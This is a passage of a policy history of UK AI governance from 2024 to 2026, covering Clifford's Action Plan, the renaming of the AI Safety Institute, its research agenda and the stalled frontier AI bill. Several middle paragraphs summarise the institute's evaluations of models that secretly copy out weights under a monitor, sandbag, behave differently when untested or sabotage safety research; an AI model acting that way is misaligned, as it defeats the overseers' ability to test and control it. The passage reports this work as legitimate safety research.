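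Recommendation 29 covers assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as its maker claims. Clifford wanted "government-backed high-quality assurance tools" and more money for new ones, partly through the institute's grants for research on systemic safety (how AI affects society as a whole). His stated aim was to "increase trust and adoption". Ministers agreed to seek extra funding and said they would also look at ways to grow the British market in AI safety.

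Four recommendations concern the regulators of particular sectors, such as medicine or finance:

- In number 25, Clifford asked the government to pay for regulators to build up their AI expertise, and said that some of the gaps needed "urgent addressing".
- Under number 26, departments would tell their regulators to focus on "enabling safe AI innovation". Ministers agreed, but only where they saw a problem and where the law allowed such guidance.
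- Number 27 covers "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Clifford suggested them for driverless vehicles, drones and robots.
- Under number 28, every regulator would have to publish a yearly account of how it had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI", with figures such as the time it took to issue guidance or decide on licences.

Many regulators already have a Growth Duty, a legal obligation to take account of economic growth, which Clifford cited in his introduction to this group of recommendations. Recommendation 28 would have put public pressure on them to act on that duty. He did not propose that they also report the harms they had prevented or the unsafe products they had kept off the market. A regulator that wanted a good yearly report would therefore have had a reason to speed up approvals but no equivalent reason to be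 careful.

Clifford suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" if the reports failed to change regulators' behaviour. It could license trial products even where a sector's own rules forbade them, and it would take on the legal liability. *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, opens with this idea. The government did not commit to it, as the trade body techUK pointed out in *The UK's AI moment*. Ministers also weakened the main proposal by saying they would "request" the reports instead of requiring them, and only from regulators with significant AI work.

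The last two recommendations under this heading have little to do with safety. Number 24 is to make the rules on text and data mining (copying large amounts of material to train AI) at least as competitive as the EU's. Number 30 is for ministers to "consider" the potential of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Only two of the eight, numbers 23 and 29, directly support safety research or testing.

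Security and safety come up under other headings. In recommendation 5, Clifford called for work with the intelligence agencies to protect data centres. In recommendation 20, he cited the institute's success in hiring as an example for the rest of government and named it as one place headhunted researchers might go. In recommendation 43, he suggested writing quality standards and performance tests into public contracts.

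### What the plan leaves out

Clifford wrote that the government must protect people, particularly marginalised groups, from "the most significant risks presented by AI", but did not specify them. The plan does not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons, biased outputs or loss of control, all of which were among the institute's original test areas. In November 2023 he had told MPs that bias, electoral interference and misinformation were "dimensions of safety", according to the UK Parliament transcript. Elsewhere in the plan, he often urged the government to accept more risk. He wanted it to tolerate scientific and technical risk when backing start-ups, and to "absorb some risk" in general.

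Much of this follows from the commission, since Kyle had asked for a growth plan and had kept the law on frontier models for a separate consultation. But the terms did not prevent Clifford from including a paragraph on the dangers, which he had explained fluently to MPs 14 months earlier.

The reasons for having an institute had also changed. In the institute's founding paper of 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that government should test models because companies tested their own to no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. It wanted some tests to be free of commercial pressure. It also argued that only governments could test for threats to national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge, and that governments could not regulate well without understanding the technology.

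In the plan, Clifford argued for further investment in the institute so that it would remain a world leader and stay attractive to top researchers. He added that its success was a growing source of "international influence for the UK". These would be good reasons to fund almost any successful national laboratory, but they don't explain what would go wrong if the government stopped testing models. A minister who needed to save money could more easily cut a source of prestige than a body that does a job nobody else can do.

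The older paper also contained a growth argument, since DSIT expected safer AI to lead to wider adoption. The plan keeps that argument but omits the ones about unverified company tests and national security. Ministers may have taken those for granted by then, but a reader who knew the subject only from the plan would not have learned why Britain needed the institute, only that it was admired.

### How Clifford connected safety and growth

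The plan links safety to growth in two ways, one of which had appeared in Clifford's 2023 evidence. Well-designed rules and good checks make people trust AI, which leads them to use it. Clear rules also give businesses the confidence to invest. As precedents, he cited the sandboxes that had helped financial technology start-ups and the successful cyber security industry that Britain had built.

The other link is ownership. Companies trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, and Clifford expected similar growth by 2029. He also expected systems that could plan and act to achieve a goal "very soon". He argued that the people and countries that decided how these systems worked, including "their approach to safety", would have great influence over everyone else, so Britain had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with its own companies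 at the frontier.

Clifford planned to achieve this through Recommendation 50, the UK Sovereign AI unit. The unit would invest in companies and help them with data centres, public data, recruitment and contacts in the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI was governed. He compared the approach to the industrial policy of Japan's trade ministry and of Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

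In 2023 Clifford had used a very similar forecast to argue that governments had to test new models. In the plan, the forecast is mainly a reason to invest. A government can do both, but Clifford did not explain how a stake in a company would give ministers a say over its safety decisions, whether through a board seat, a veto over releases or something else. He also did not discuss the awkward position of a government that owns shares in a company whose models its own institute has to test.

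Clifford called the strategy an "asymmetric bet" because he judged the risks of investing too little to be much greater than those of investing too much. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from today's tools and better infrastructure, but if it continued, a country without a stake would leave the important decisions to others. This is a reasonable argument about money, but it largely leaves out whether more capable models would also be more dangerous, which had been his main concern in front of MPs.

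### Clifford as the prime minister's adviser

On the day the plan came out, Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser. The post was unpaid, and Clifford reported directly to Starmer and Kyle. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) lists four tasks, which again do not include safety: to advise on growing the AI industry and spreading its use, attract talented people and entrepreneurs, act as an ambassador on AI (including to the leading companies), and advise on Britain's sovereign capability. He led a team drawn from No 10 and DSIT and worked closely with the AI Opportunities Unit, which reported to Kyle on how departments were carrying out the plan.

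Clifford was also still vice-chair of the institute's advisory board in July 2025, according to ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025). His terms as adviser, in the UK government register, state that DSIT did not expect the two posts to conflict. He was therefore courting AI companies on the prime minister's behalf while advising the body that tested their models. This could have helped the institute, because someone who knew its work had regular access to Starmer. The published descriptions of the two posts don't show whether he used that access to argue for the institute.

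In early June 2025, a minister listed the plan's results so far for the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The government had opened applications for growth zones, held the first meeting of an AI Energy Council, and signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. It was also delivering supercomputers that would increase public computing capacity for AI thirtyfold. Clifford joined Anthropic in 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

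The growth zones came from Clifford's plan, but not all of these measures did. The government added the Energy Council, which was not among his 50 recommendations. Ministers had announced one of the supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, in September 2023, when Sunak was prime minister.

That month's spending review set aside £2 billion for AI, which Clifford mentioned when he announced his departure, according to Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons*. In January 2026, six months after he left, a progress report listed as the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* stated that the government had met its commitments on 38 of 50 actions. Several of the commitments had been only to publish a strategy or look at options, so the figure doesn't mean that 38 of Clifford's ideas were in operation.

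Clifford announced on 20 June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July. He explained that he had a sick family member and that it had been "a very intense year" (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*). He called the year a "tour of duty" and gave the family reason to head off speculation (Hersey, 2025, *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*). He also praised Starmer and Kyle for their "enormous personal investment" in AI (The Stack, *UK PM's AI tsar is stepping down*). These accounts show no sign of a quarrel over policy. His appointment had been due to run until 12 January 2026, so he served a little over half of it.

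He remained chair of both ARIA and Entrepreneur First, and told his followers he meant to spend his career on "making AI go well for the UK and the world". The phrase is common among people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, but it could equally describe an investor's hopes.

The government had not named a successor when Clifford announced his departure. Baxter (2025), in *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role*, thought the timing was bad because copyright was still in dispute, the civil service had only begun to adopt AI, and the National Data Library looked as if it might never get started. Baxter also described Clifford as the "bridge between successive governments". This fits his career, although his seat on the institute's advisory board was the only AI policy post he held continuously from Sunak's government into Starmer's.

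### The welcome and the objections

ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* reported a largely warm industry response to a policy "less cautious" than the previous government's. Gavin Poole, chief executive of the London technology campus Here East, also saw a shift from caution to assertiveness, and worried mainly that ministers would be too slow. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy President responds to AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the engineer John Lazar welcomed the extra computing power and the data library but wanted them to serve small AI companies and the public.

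*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, placed the change within Labour's own first months. It said the new government had said little about AI before the plan, and had mostly stressed protection against risk. It described the plan as arguably Labour's first concrete commitment to AI investment. This is a little unfair to Kyle's statement of July 2024, which was mostly about growth, but it suggests that people in business noticed the change of emphasis only when the plan appeared.

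Other lawyers found the result lopsided. The title of Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) plays on SWOT analysis, the business exercise of listing strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The firm also noted, correctly, that Clifford had not dealt with possible AI legislation in any detail, although Kyle had not asked him to.

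Lord Holmes, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, raised a more constructive objection in the House of Lords. He called the report excellent but argued that, since its recommendations reached across the whole economy and society, the rules on AI should too, and that people should be able to expect the same protection wherever they met it. Clifford's design leaves each sector to its own regulator, and the only exception is a central body that would relax the rules. The government's planned law would not have met the objection either, because it covered only the few companies that build the most powerful models and so would not have helped someone turned down for a job by a badly designed hiring system.

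### The plan and the three readings

Recommendation 23 is the best evidence that Clifford moderated the turn, if he did. Kyle's terms did not mention safety, yet Clifford asked for the safety institute to grow. He was less warm about the Alan Turing Institute, which he asked ministers only to "consider". He had no declared role there, and the safety institute's founders had hoped in 2023 to build on its work on AI's social effects. One would expect this preference from someone protecting work he had helped to start. But the ministers needed little persuasion, because Labour's manifesto had already promised requirements for the makers of the most powerful models, and Kyle had promised to put the safety institute into law.

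The text better fits the view that Clifford recast safety. He presented it mostly as a source of trust, adoption, influence and even new business, and left out the dangers that had led to the institute's creation. But he did not propose dropping any line of research or advise against the promised law, and "societal resilience" is broad enough to include bias and other social harms. He had also been making the case for adoption since 2023, and Labour's brief called for only that half of his argument.

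Clifford's influence is harder to judge, because the direction was largely set by the time he wrote. Clark told the Lords committee in December 2024 that Britain had spent "several years honing just the safety aspects of AI", and that a focus on opportunities was this government's "step change". "Several years" was an exaggeration, since the safety taskforce dated only from 2023, but she was describing a choice that ministers regarded as their own. Clifford may have influenced even that choice, because his post began four days before Kyle published the terms of reference.

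Clifford's influence is easier to see where the plan goes into detail. The new body to back British AI companies followed his design closely, including its offer of data, talent and contacts in the security services. Ministers weakened his proposed requirement for regulators to a request. This suggests that he had a real effect on how Labour pursued growth, but much less on its decision to pursue it. At the end of January 2025, the government's promises on safety were still the two Kyle had made the previous July, and it had yet to carry out either.

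## The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute, 2025

On 14 February 2025, a month after the government published Clifford's Action Plan, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its initials, AISI, and its leaders. Hogarth was still chair, Ilott director and Leung chief technology officer, and all three had helped to build it in 2023. They presumably had a large say in what its researchers studied, whereas ministers commissioned the Action Plan and may have edited it. The institute's research before and after the renaming is therefore better evidence than the plan of what summit-era people did under Labour.

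A day before the announcement, Axios (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Britain was about to remove "safety" from the institute's name, and linked this to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a main goal of AI policy. Earlier that week, US Vice President JD Vance had told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's joint statement. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national safety.

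### What Kyle announced

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the speech, said the institute would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research organisation) and the National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ).

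Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee. He told her he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, including "open" models, which anyone can download.

Some of this was not entirely new. The press release described the work with the defence laboratory as still to come, but Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute's scientists were already doing it. Open models had been within the institute's scope since 2023, and the director of GCHQ had sat on its advisory board from the beginning. The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition.

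The press release said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle's written statement was milder, saying that the institute's work did not "centre" on those subjects and that the new name reflected the priorities its team had always had. This is wrong about the original remit. When the institute opened, the UK government promised that the institute would explore all the risks of frontier models, including "social harms like bias and misinformation".

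Freedom of speech, by contrast, was not one of the institute's four original test areas, so Kyle was ruling out something the institute had never planned to study. He was probably thinking of American conservatives, some of whom regarded work on AI safety as a cover for censorship.

Kyle said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a grant programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He did not say whether either would get to examine frontier models before release, as the institute did.

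The government kept the tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The press release does not mention loss of control, but Kyle raised it ten days later in both the statement and the letter. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that nobody knew the full extent of these risks, but that Britain could not ignore them.

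Summit-era people contributed to this warning, at least indirectly. The government commissioned Bengio's report at the Bletchley summit, Bengio sat on the institute's advisory board, and the institute ran the report's secretariat, as Ilott and Leung had mentioned in their review of its first year. It is not known whether anyone from the institute asked Kyle to include the passage, but the report gave him an authority to cite when he wanted to keep loss of control within a "security" institute's work.

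Kyle also said the change would help the country to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research.

### Who chose the name

Kyle told Parliament, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". Neither he nor his department said who had first suggested the change. In his letter to Onwurah, he gave one further reason, that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, but he cited no polling or consultation.

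The press release quotes only one of the institute's leaders, Hogarth. He said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", and that the new team and closer ties with the security services were the next stage. His record partly supports this, since both near-term risks he singled out in 2023 were security problems.

But the institute had not usually described itself this way. In November 2024, three months before the renaming, Ilott and Leung wrote that "AI safety isn't sci-fi" and called the institute a technical authority on AI safety. They mentioned safety far more often than security. Neither contributed to the press release.

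Hogarth's supportive quotation in the minister's announcement shows that he accepted the change in public. Such quotations from a chair are routine, and he could hardly have criticised the new name there and stayed in his post. The public record does not show whether he, Ilott or Leung sought the new name, went along with it, or argued against it in private.

### What the institute studied before and after

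Three documents can be compared: the 2023 founding paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the first-year review by Ilott and Leung, and *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published under its new name in 2025.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | First-year review, November 2024 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more than 80 automated tests |
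| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without details |
| Other crime | Only in part | No | Yes, a new area |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not by name | No |
| Other effects on society | Yes, including privacy and trust in institutions | Yes, with grants for outside research | Yes, including jobs and infrastructure |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
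| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, through tests of autonomous abilities | Yes, with separate work on autonomous systems and on control |
| Alignment | Basic safety research in general | Not by name | Yes |

The institute kept all four of its original test areas but dropped bias and discrimination, as Kyle had said it would. Privacy, which the founding paper also listed, no longer has its own area, although nobody had mentioned privacy in the announcement.

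The first-year review suggests that bias was becoming a lower priority before Kyle intervened. Ilott and Leung wrote that they tested for "impacts on society", but their examples of danger were cyberattacks, models that resist human control, and the manipulation of populations. A single short article is weak evidence, since they may have left bias out for lack of space. But if the omission reflects their priorities, the institute's leaders had already begun to narrow its work when Kyle's announcement made the change official.

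The institute worked extensively on loss of control and had built 50 tasks to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model does a legitimate job while secretly trying to copy out another model's weights, and a second AI system watches for signs of the theft. The institute also planned tests for "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. A model might misbehave too rarely for a limited test to catch, only after the date when testing would normally be over, or only when it judges that nobody is testing it.

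A separate group worked on "control", which means monitoring and restricting AI systems in case they are not trustworthy. Its researchers copied the computer systems and code that AI companies use internally. They then gave models a legitimate task and a hidden one, such as sabotaging safety research, to see whether the company's defences would catch the hidden task. The word "security" suits this research quite well, since it treats the model as a possible intruder.

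Alignment research fits less easily under the word "security". The institute wanted to keep AI systems honest even if they became far more capable than people. It sought mathematical proofs that some statement about a model's honesty must hold if the model's training has run to completion. Researchers would then need experiments to check whether training does run to completion. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess claims too difficult to check directly. The institute also planned to work on a known weakness of debate, which is that a dishonest system can quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest one would need an impractical amount of time to refute. A minister who wanted a narrow unit to fight crime and foreign attackers would have had little reason to fund this research.

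By contrast, the criminal misuse work was at an early stage. With other parts of government, the institute had collected requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, put them to a range of models, and used another model to grade the answers. This measured whether models would comply, but not whether their answers would be useful to a criminal. The tests also covered only text and single questions. Child sexual abuse images, the example ministers had stressed in February, appear in the agenda as an "emerging area" that the institute was still exploring.

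The institute even began new research on societal resilience in 2025. It would cover overreliance on AI, changes in the job market, AI in essential infrastructure, and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact. Another team studied emotional attachment to chatbots and planned to find out whether taking AI's advice on health or relationships leaves people better or worse off. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, stated that the institute now dealt "only" with security risks. The research agenda contradicts this, unless "security" covers almost any serious harm.

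Most of the new language is in the agenda's introduction, where the institute began with economic growth and public services and said that Britain must deal with "serious security risks" to build trust and ensure safe adoption. But it still called itself the largest government team working on "AI safety and security research". It also acknowledged that changes in the technology and "government and international priorities" had influenced its programme.

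### Budgets, staff and later studies

The institute's funding appears to have grown. The senior DSIT official Emran Mian told MPs that it had £100 million for the financial year 2023–24 and the next. By the first half of 2026, the AI Security Institute reported £66 million per financial year. Mian probably meant £100 million across both years, in which case annual funding rose by about a third before inflation. If he meant £100 million in each year, it fell by about a third. The £500 million that Burnham cited in November 2026 does not show whether funding grew, because only part of it is for frontier testing.

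The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had more than 30 by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by the first half of 2026. Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in November 2024, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came after the renaming, but there is no sign that the new name led to a smaller team. The institute also had priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power.

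The institute's grants changed in size, and ministers described them differently. In 2024 the institute funded outside research on systemic risks. In 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the fund would support national security, public confidence and wider adoption of AI. By the first half of 2026, the institute reported more than £15 million in grant funding.

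The institute continued testing models throughout. It evaluated 16 in its first year. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing and found that safeguards in AI models seemed to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

One of the institute's later studies, published in Science, used large experiments to learn what makes conversational AI persuasive. The founding paper had listed persuasion and effects on democracy among the social harms to test, so this research belongs to the part of the remit that critics feared Kyle had abandoned.

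The other compared open models with the leading closed ones on cyber skills. The AI Security Institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Dangerous skills that first appear in a closed model may therefore be freely available within half a year, and a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Kyle had asked for this kind of study when he told the institute to test models from anywhere.

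### The dispute over "safety" and "security"

On the day of the announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that safety is about preventing harm in general, whereas security usually implies an attacker. An aircraft with a badly designed wing is unsafe even if nobody wants it to crash. Critics feared that a security institute would ignore unintended harms, such as an AI hiring system treating some applicants unfairly.

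The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, made this argument most fully. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said the government seemed to be turning toward "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". In a statement reported in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he said bias was already causing real harm and the government had once promised to address it through this institute. He also mentioned inequality, jobs and the environment. Birtwistle thought the change was out of step with what the public wanted, but Kyle told Onwurah the opposite ten days later. In The Independent, Birtwistle warned that ignoring bias could turn people against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

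The research agenda confirms that Birtwistle was right about bias, but he was too pessimistic about the rest. The institute went on to study jobs and added work on society, although inequality and the environment are not among its listed risks. The loss of work on bias is more serious than it may seem, because the institute could test leading models before the public used them. The department's other programmes might support good research on fairness without ever getting that early access.

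Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to frontier AI for defence and national security. Without mentioning bias, she argued that such systems could themselves endanger the country because they are vulnerable to cyberattack and an enemy might extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate this, but feared that superficial tests would give the systems "a clean chit" before they were ready. She said the testing had to be independent of any partnership with industry.

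This concern is much harder to test. Kyle described the work with the defence laboratory as assessing what advanced AI can do in "dual-use" science, meaning research that could help make either medicines or weapons. That is different from preparing AI for the armed forces to use, and none of the research areas in the 2025 agenda is about approving military systems. But the institute said it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it left its dual-use science work out of the agenda. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute shared much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out what Khlaaf feared. Her point about independence applies whatever the institute's name, because the institute depended on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models.

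Other critics thought the institute should have moved further from risk. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, argued that the institute had always focused mainly on extreme dangers, so dropping its work on bias changed little. ITIF wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to help organisations use AI. Kyle did not do this, even though his government had just accepted a plan that was largely about increasing the use of AI.

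Those who wanted to protect research on catastrophic risk could answer the critics by arguing that a security institute would be harder for Vance's allies to attack, and that the tests on self-copying, deception and control could continue inside it. The Center for AI Policy observed that "safety" had become a partisan word in the United States, though the group also worried about a dangerous narrowing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar view. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

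The institute's staff grew and it did extensive work on loss of control, which is consistent with this defence. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to deepen the partnership between their two institutes. By then the American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name.

But the same things might have happened under the old name. In Britain the institute faced little obvious threat, since ministers had already promised to put it into law. Any attack would have come from Washington, where the new name offered limited protection. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days.

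There is also no public evidence that Hogarth, Ilott or Leung saw the name as cover for research on loss of control. Hogarth said nearly the opposite, that security had been the institute's purpose all along. The renaming shows that such research could survive, and probably expand, under the security label, but not that summit-era people chose the label for that purpose.

The label may still limit what the institute can do in future. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, which would serve both safety and growth. They consider this outside its present remit as a "security research body", and say ministers would have to widen it.

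### A director from GCHQ

Ilott left the director's post in 2025 for a promotion within DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him. The institute confirmed the appointment only after a news site asked about it in October, when Beaumont had already been there about a month, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and was not one of the summit-era people. At GCHQ he had overseen efforts to understand threats from AI and to speed up its responsible use by the intelligence services, according to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*. He had also run an AI research laboratory and helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents.

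Transformer wrote that Beaumont's arrival seemed to "cement" the focus on national security. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described it as a step toward defence and away from safety. Beaumont said he wanted the institute to become a lasting authority on AI security. He also said that nobody knew what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that government should "resist false certainty" and build evidence.

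The published programme changed little under him. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a written answer given for the government on 28 October 2025, lists the institute's priorities as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems. The wording is almost identical to a passage in the research agenda that the institute wrote while Ilott was director.

During Beaumont's time as director, the AI Security Institute listed seven example research areas on its website. Three, alignment, control and autonomy, concern AI systems that do not behave as people intend. Two more, human influence and societal resilience, are mostly about effects on society. The list does not include criminal misuse, the subject of a team that ministers created when they renamed the institute. These are only examples, so the team had not necessarily closed, but the omission is odd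 if Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, was pulling the institute toward crime and security.

In an interview published in May 2026, Beaumont told The Star that one of his main fears was how well the technology mimics human behaviour. His researchers were then studying whether models can detect testing and change their behaviour in response. Ilott's institute had planned this research in 2025.

Ministers' descriptions were more likely to change. When asked in March 2026 whether the government's models of frontier risk were good enough, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the institute worked with the national security community to make sure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

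The AI Security Institute published several pieces on cyber security in mid-2026, including one in which its engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform. Hogarth had already put cyberattacks first in 2023, and any director would probably have given more time to them as models became better at hacking, so these publications are weak evidence of Beaumont's influence. Another study from the same period, which has little to do with GCHQ's interests, found that standard tests can underestimate AI agents because they limit the computing power the agents may use.

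The programme therefore did not depend on having a summit-era director. This is only weak evidence against the idea that individuals made the difference, because most of the others stayed. Leung was still chief technology officer, Irving and Summerfield still led the science, Hogarth was still chair, and Ilott now oversaw the institute. Beaumont was also only ever described as interim director, which would have made it harder for him to redirect more than 100 technical staff even if he had wanted to. He still held the post in late May 2026. By November the institute again had summit-era directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

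## The promised law on the most powerful AI models, 2024 to 2026

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It had not yet hired anyone to advise on the subject. Clifford had negotiated with these companies at Bletchley, and the institute tested their models. If summit-era advisers and officials could get ministers to pass any binding measure, it was most likely to be this one. By early December 2026, after 29 months in office, Labour had not passed the law.

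### What ministers wanted the law to do

Ministers were already more cautious in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for Parliament. They said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models, but did not list an AI bill among the session's planned bills. Kyle repeated the promise nine days later, when he commissioned the Action Plan, and added that the law would give the institute a permanent legal footing.

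According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), press reports soon indicated that DSIT wanted the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. DSIT reportedly also wanted it to turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

The main voluntary commitments came from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models throughout the models' lives and to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable. They also promised to explain how they would stay below those limits and to have procedures ready in case a model exceeded them. De Zoete had negotiated for Britain there, so he had worked on much of what Labour's bill would draw on.

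The Tony Blair Institute's paper called these commitments a good starting point but warned that not all of them would translate easily into law. A company can promise to set its own limit on risk, but nobody can enforce that as a legal duty without deciding what limit is acceptable. The paper proposed leaving such details to regulators and expert bodies, which could revise them as the science improved. It also called for the law to cover the reporting of incidents after release, because many risks depend on who uses a model and for what.

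In a paper, the Tony Blair Institute recommended making the AI Safety Institute independent but giving it no regulatory powers. The paper argued that companies cooperated with the AI Safety Institute because they trusted it as a technical body, and would trust it less if it could also enforce rules against them. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. Ministers had meant to make that body independent but never did, and it became less effective as a result. The paper also cautioned against defining the AI Safety Institute's role solely in terms of national security, five months before Kyle renamed it.

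Legal independence would have made a practical difference. Kyle later narrowed the institute's remit and Burnham moved it, both by announcement alone. If Parliament had written the institute's functions into law, ministers would probably have needed its consent to change them. The move in July 2026 may have given the institute more influence, but it also brought it closer to the prime minister instead of putting it at arm's length.

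### How the bill slipped

After Kyle spoke at a Financial Times conference in November 2024, lawyers expected a draft bill in the first half of 2025, according to Deniston's *What is the impact of the new “AI Opportunities Action Plan”*. In January 2025 the government was still promising to consult on legislation. When Starmer launched the Action Plan that month, he praised the Conservatives for founding the institute but said "we shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". Deniston took the plan as a sign that growth now came first.

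The first delay became public in February 2025, the month Kyle renamed the institute. Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas but would now wait until at least the summer. The sources said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

In June 2025 the same newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would deal with copyright as well as safety. This reason was very different from the one in February, and adding copyright made the safety rules harder to pass. A short bill aimed at a few large developers had few obvious opponents in Britain, whereas the government had just spent months fighting the House of Lords over AI companies' use of copyrighted work.

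Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (July 2025) that Labour had promised to fill the gap in regulation but had not yet done so. Kyle left the department that September, and Labour still had not fulfilled the promise when Starmer left office the following summer.

### Calls for a law in autumn 2026

Burnham's government came under more pressure to legislate than Starmer's had. In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords were asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, which Kelly (2026) described as a "kill switch" in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

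On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass without government support. Three days later, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from all the main parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

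The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. This did not break Labour's promise, which was to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, not to prohibit what they were trying to build. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November.

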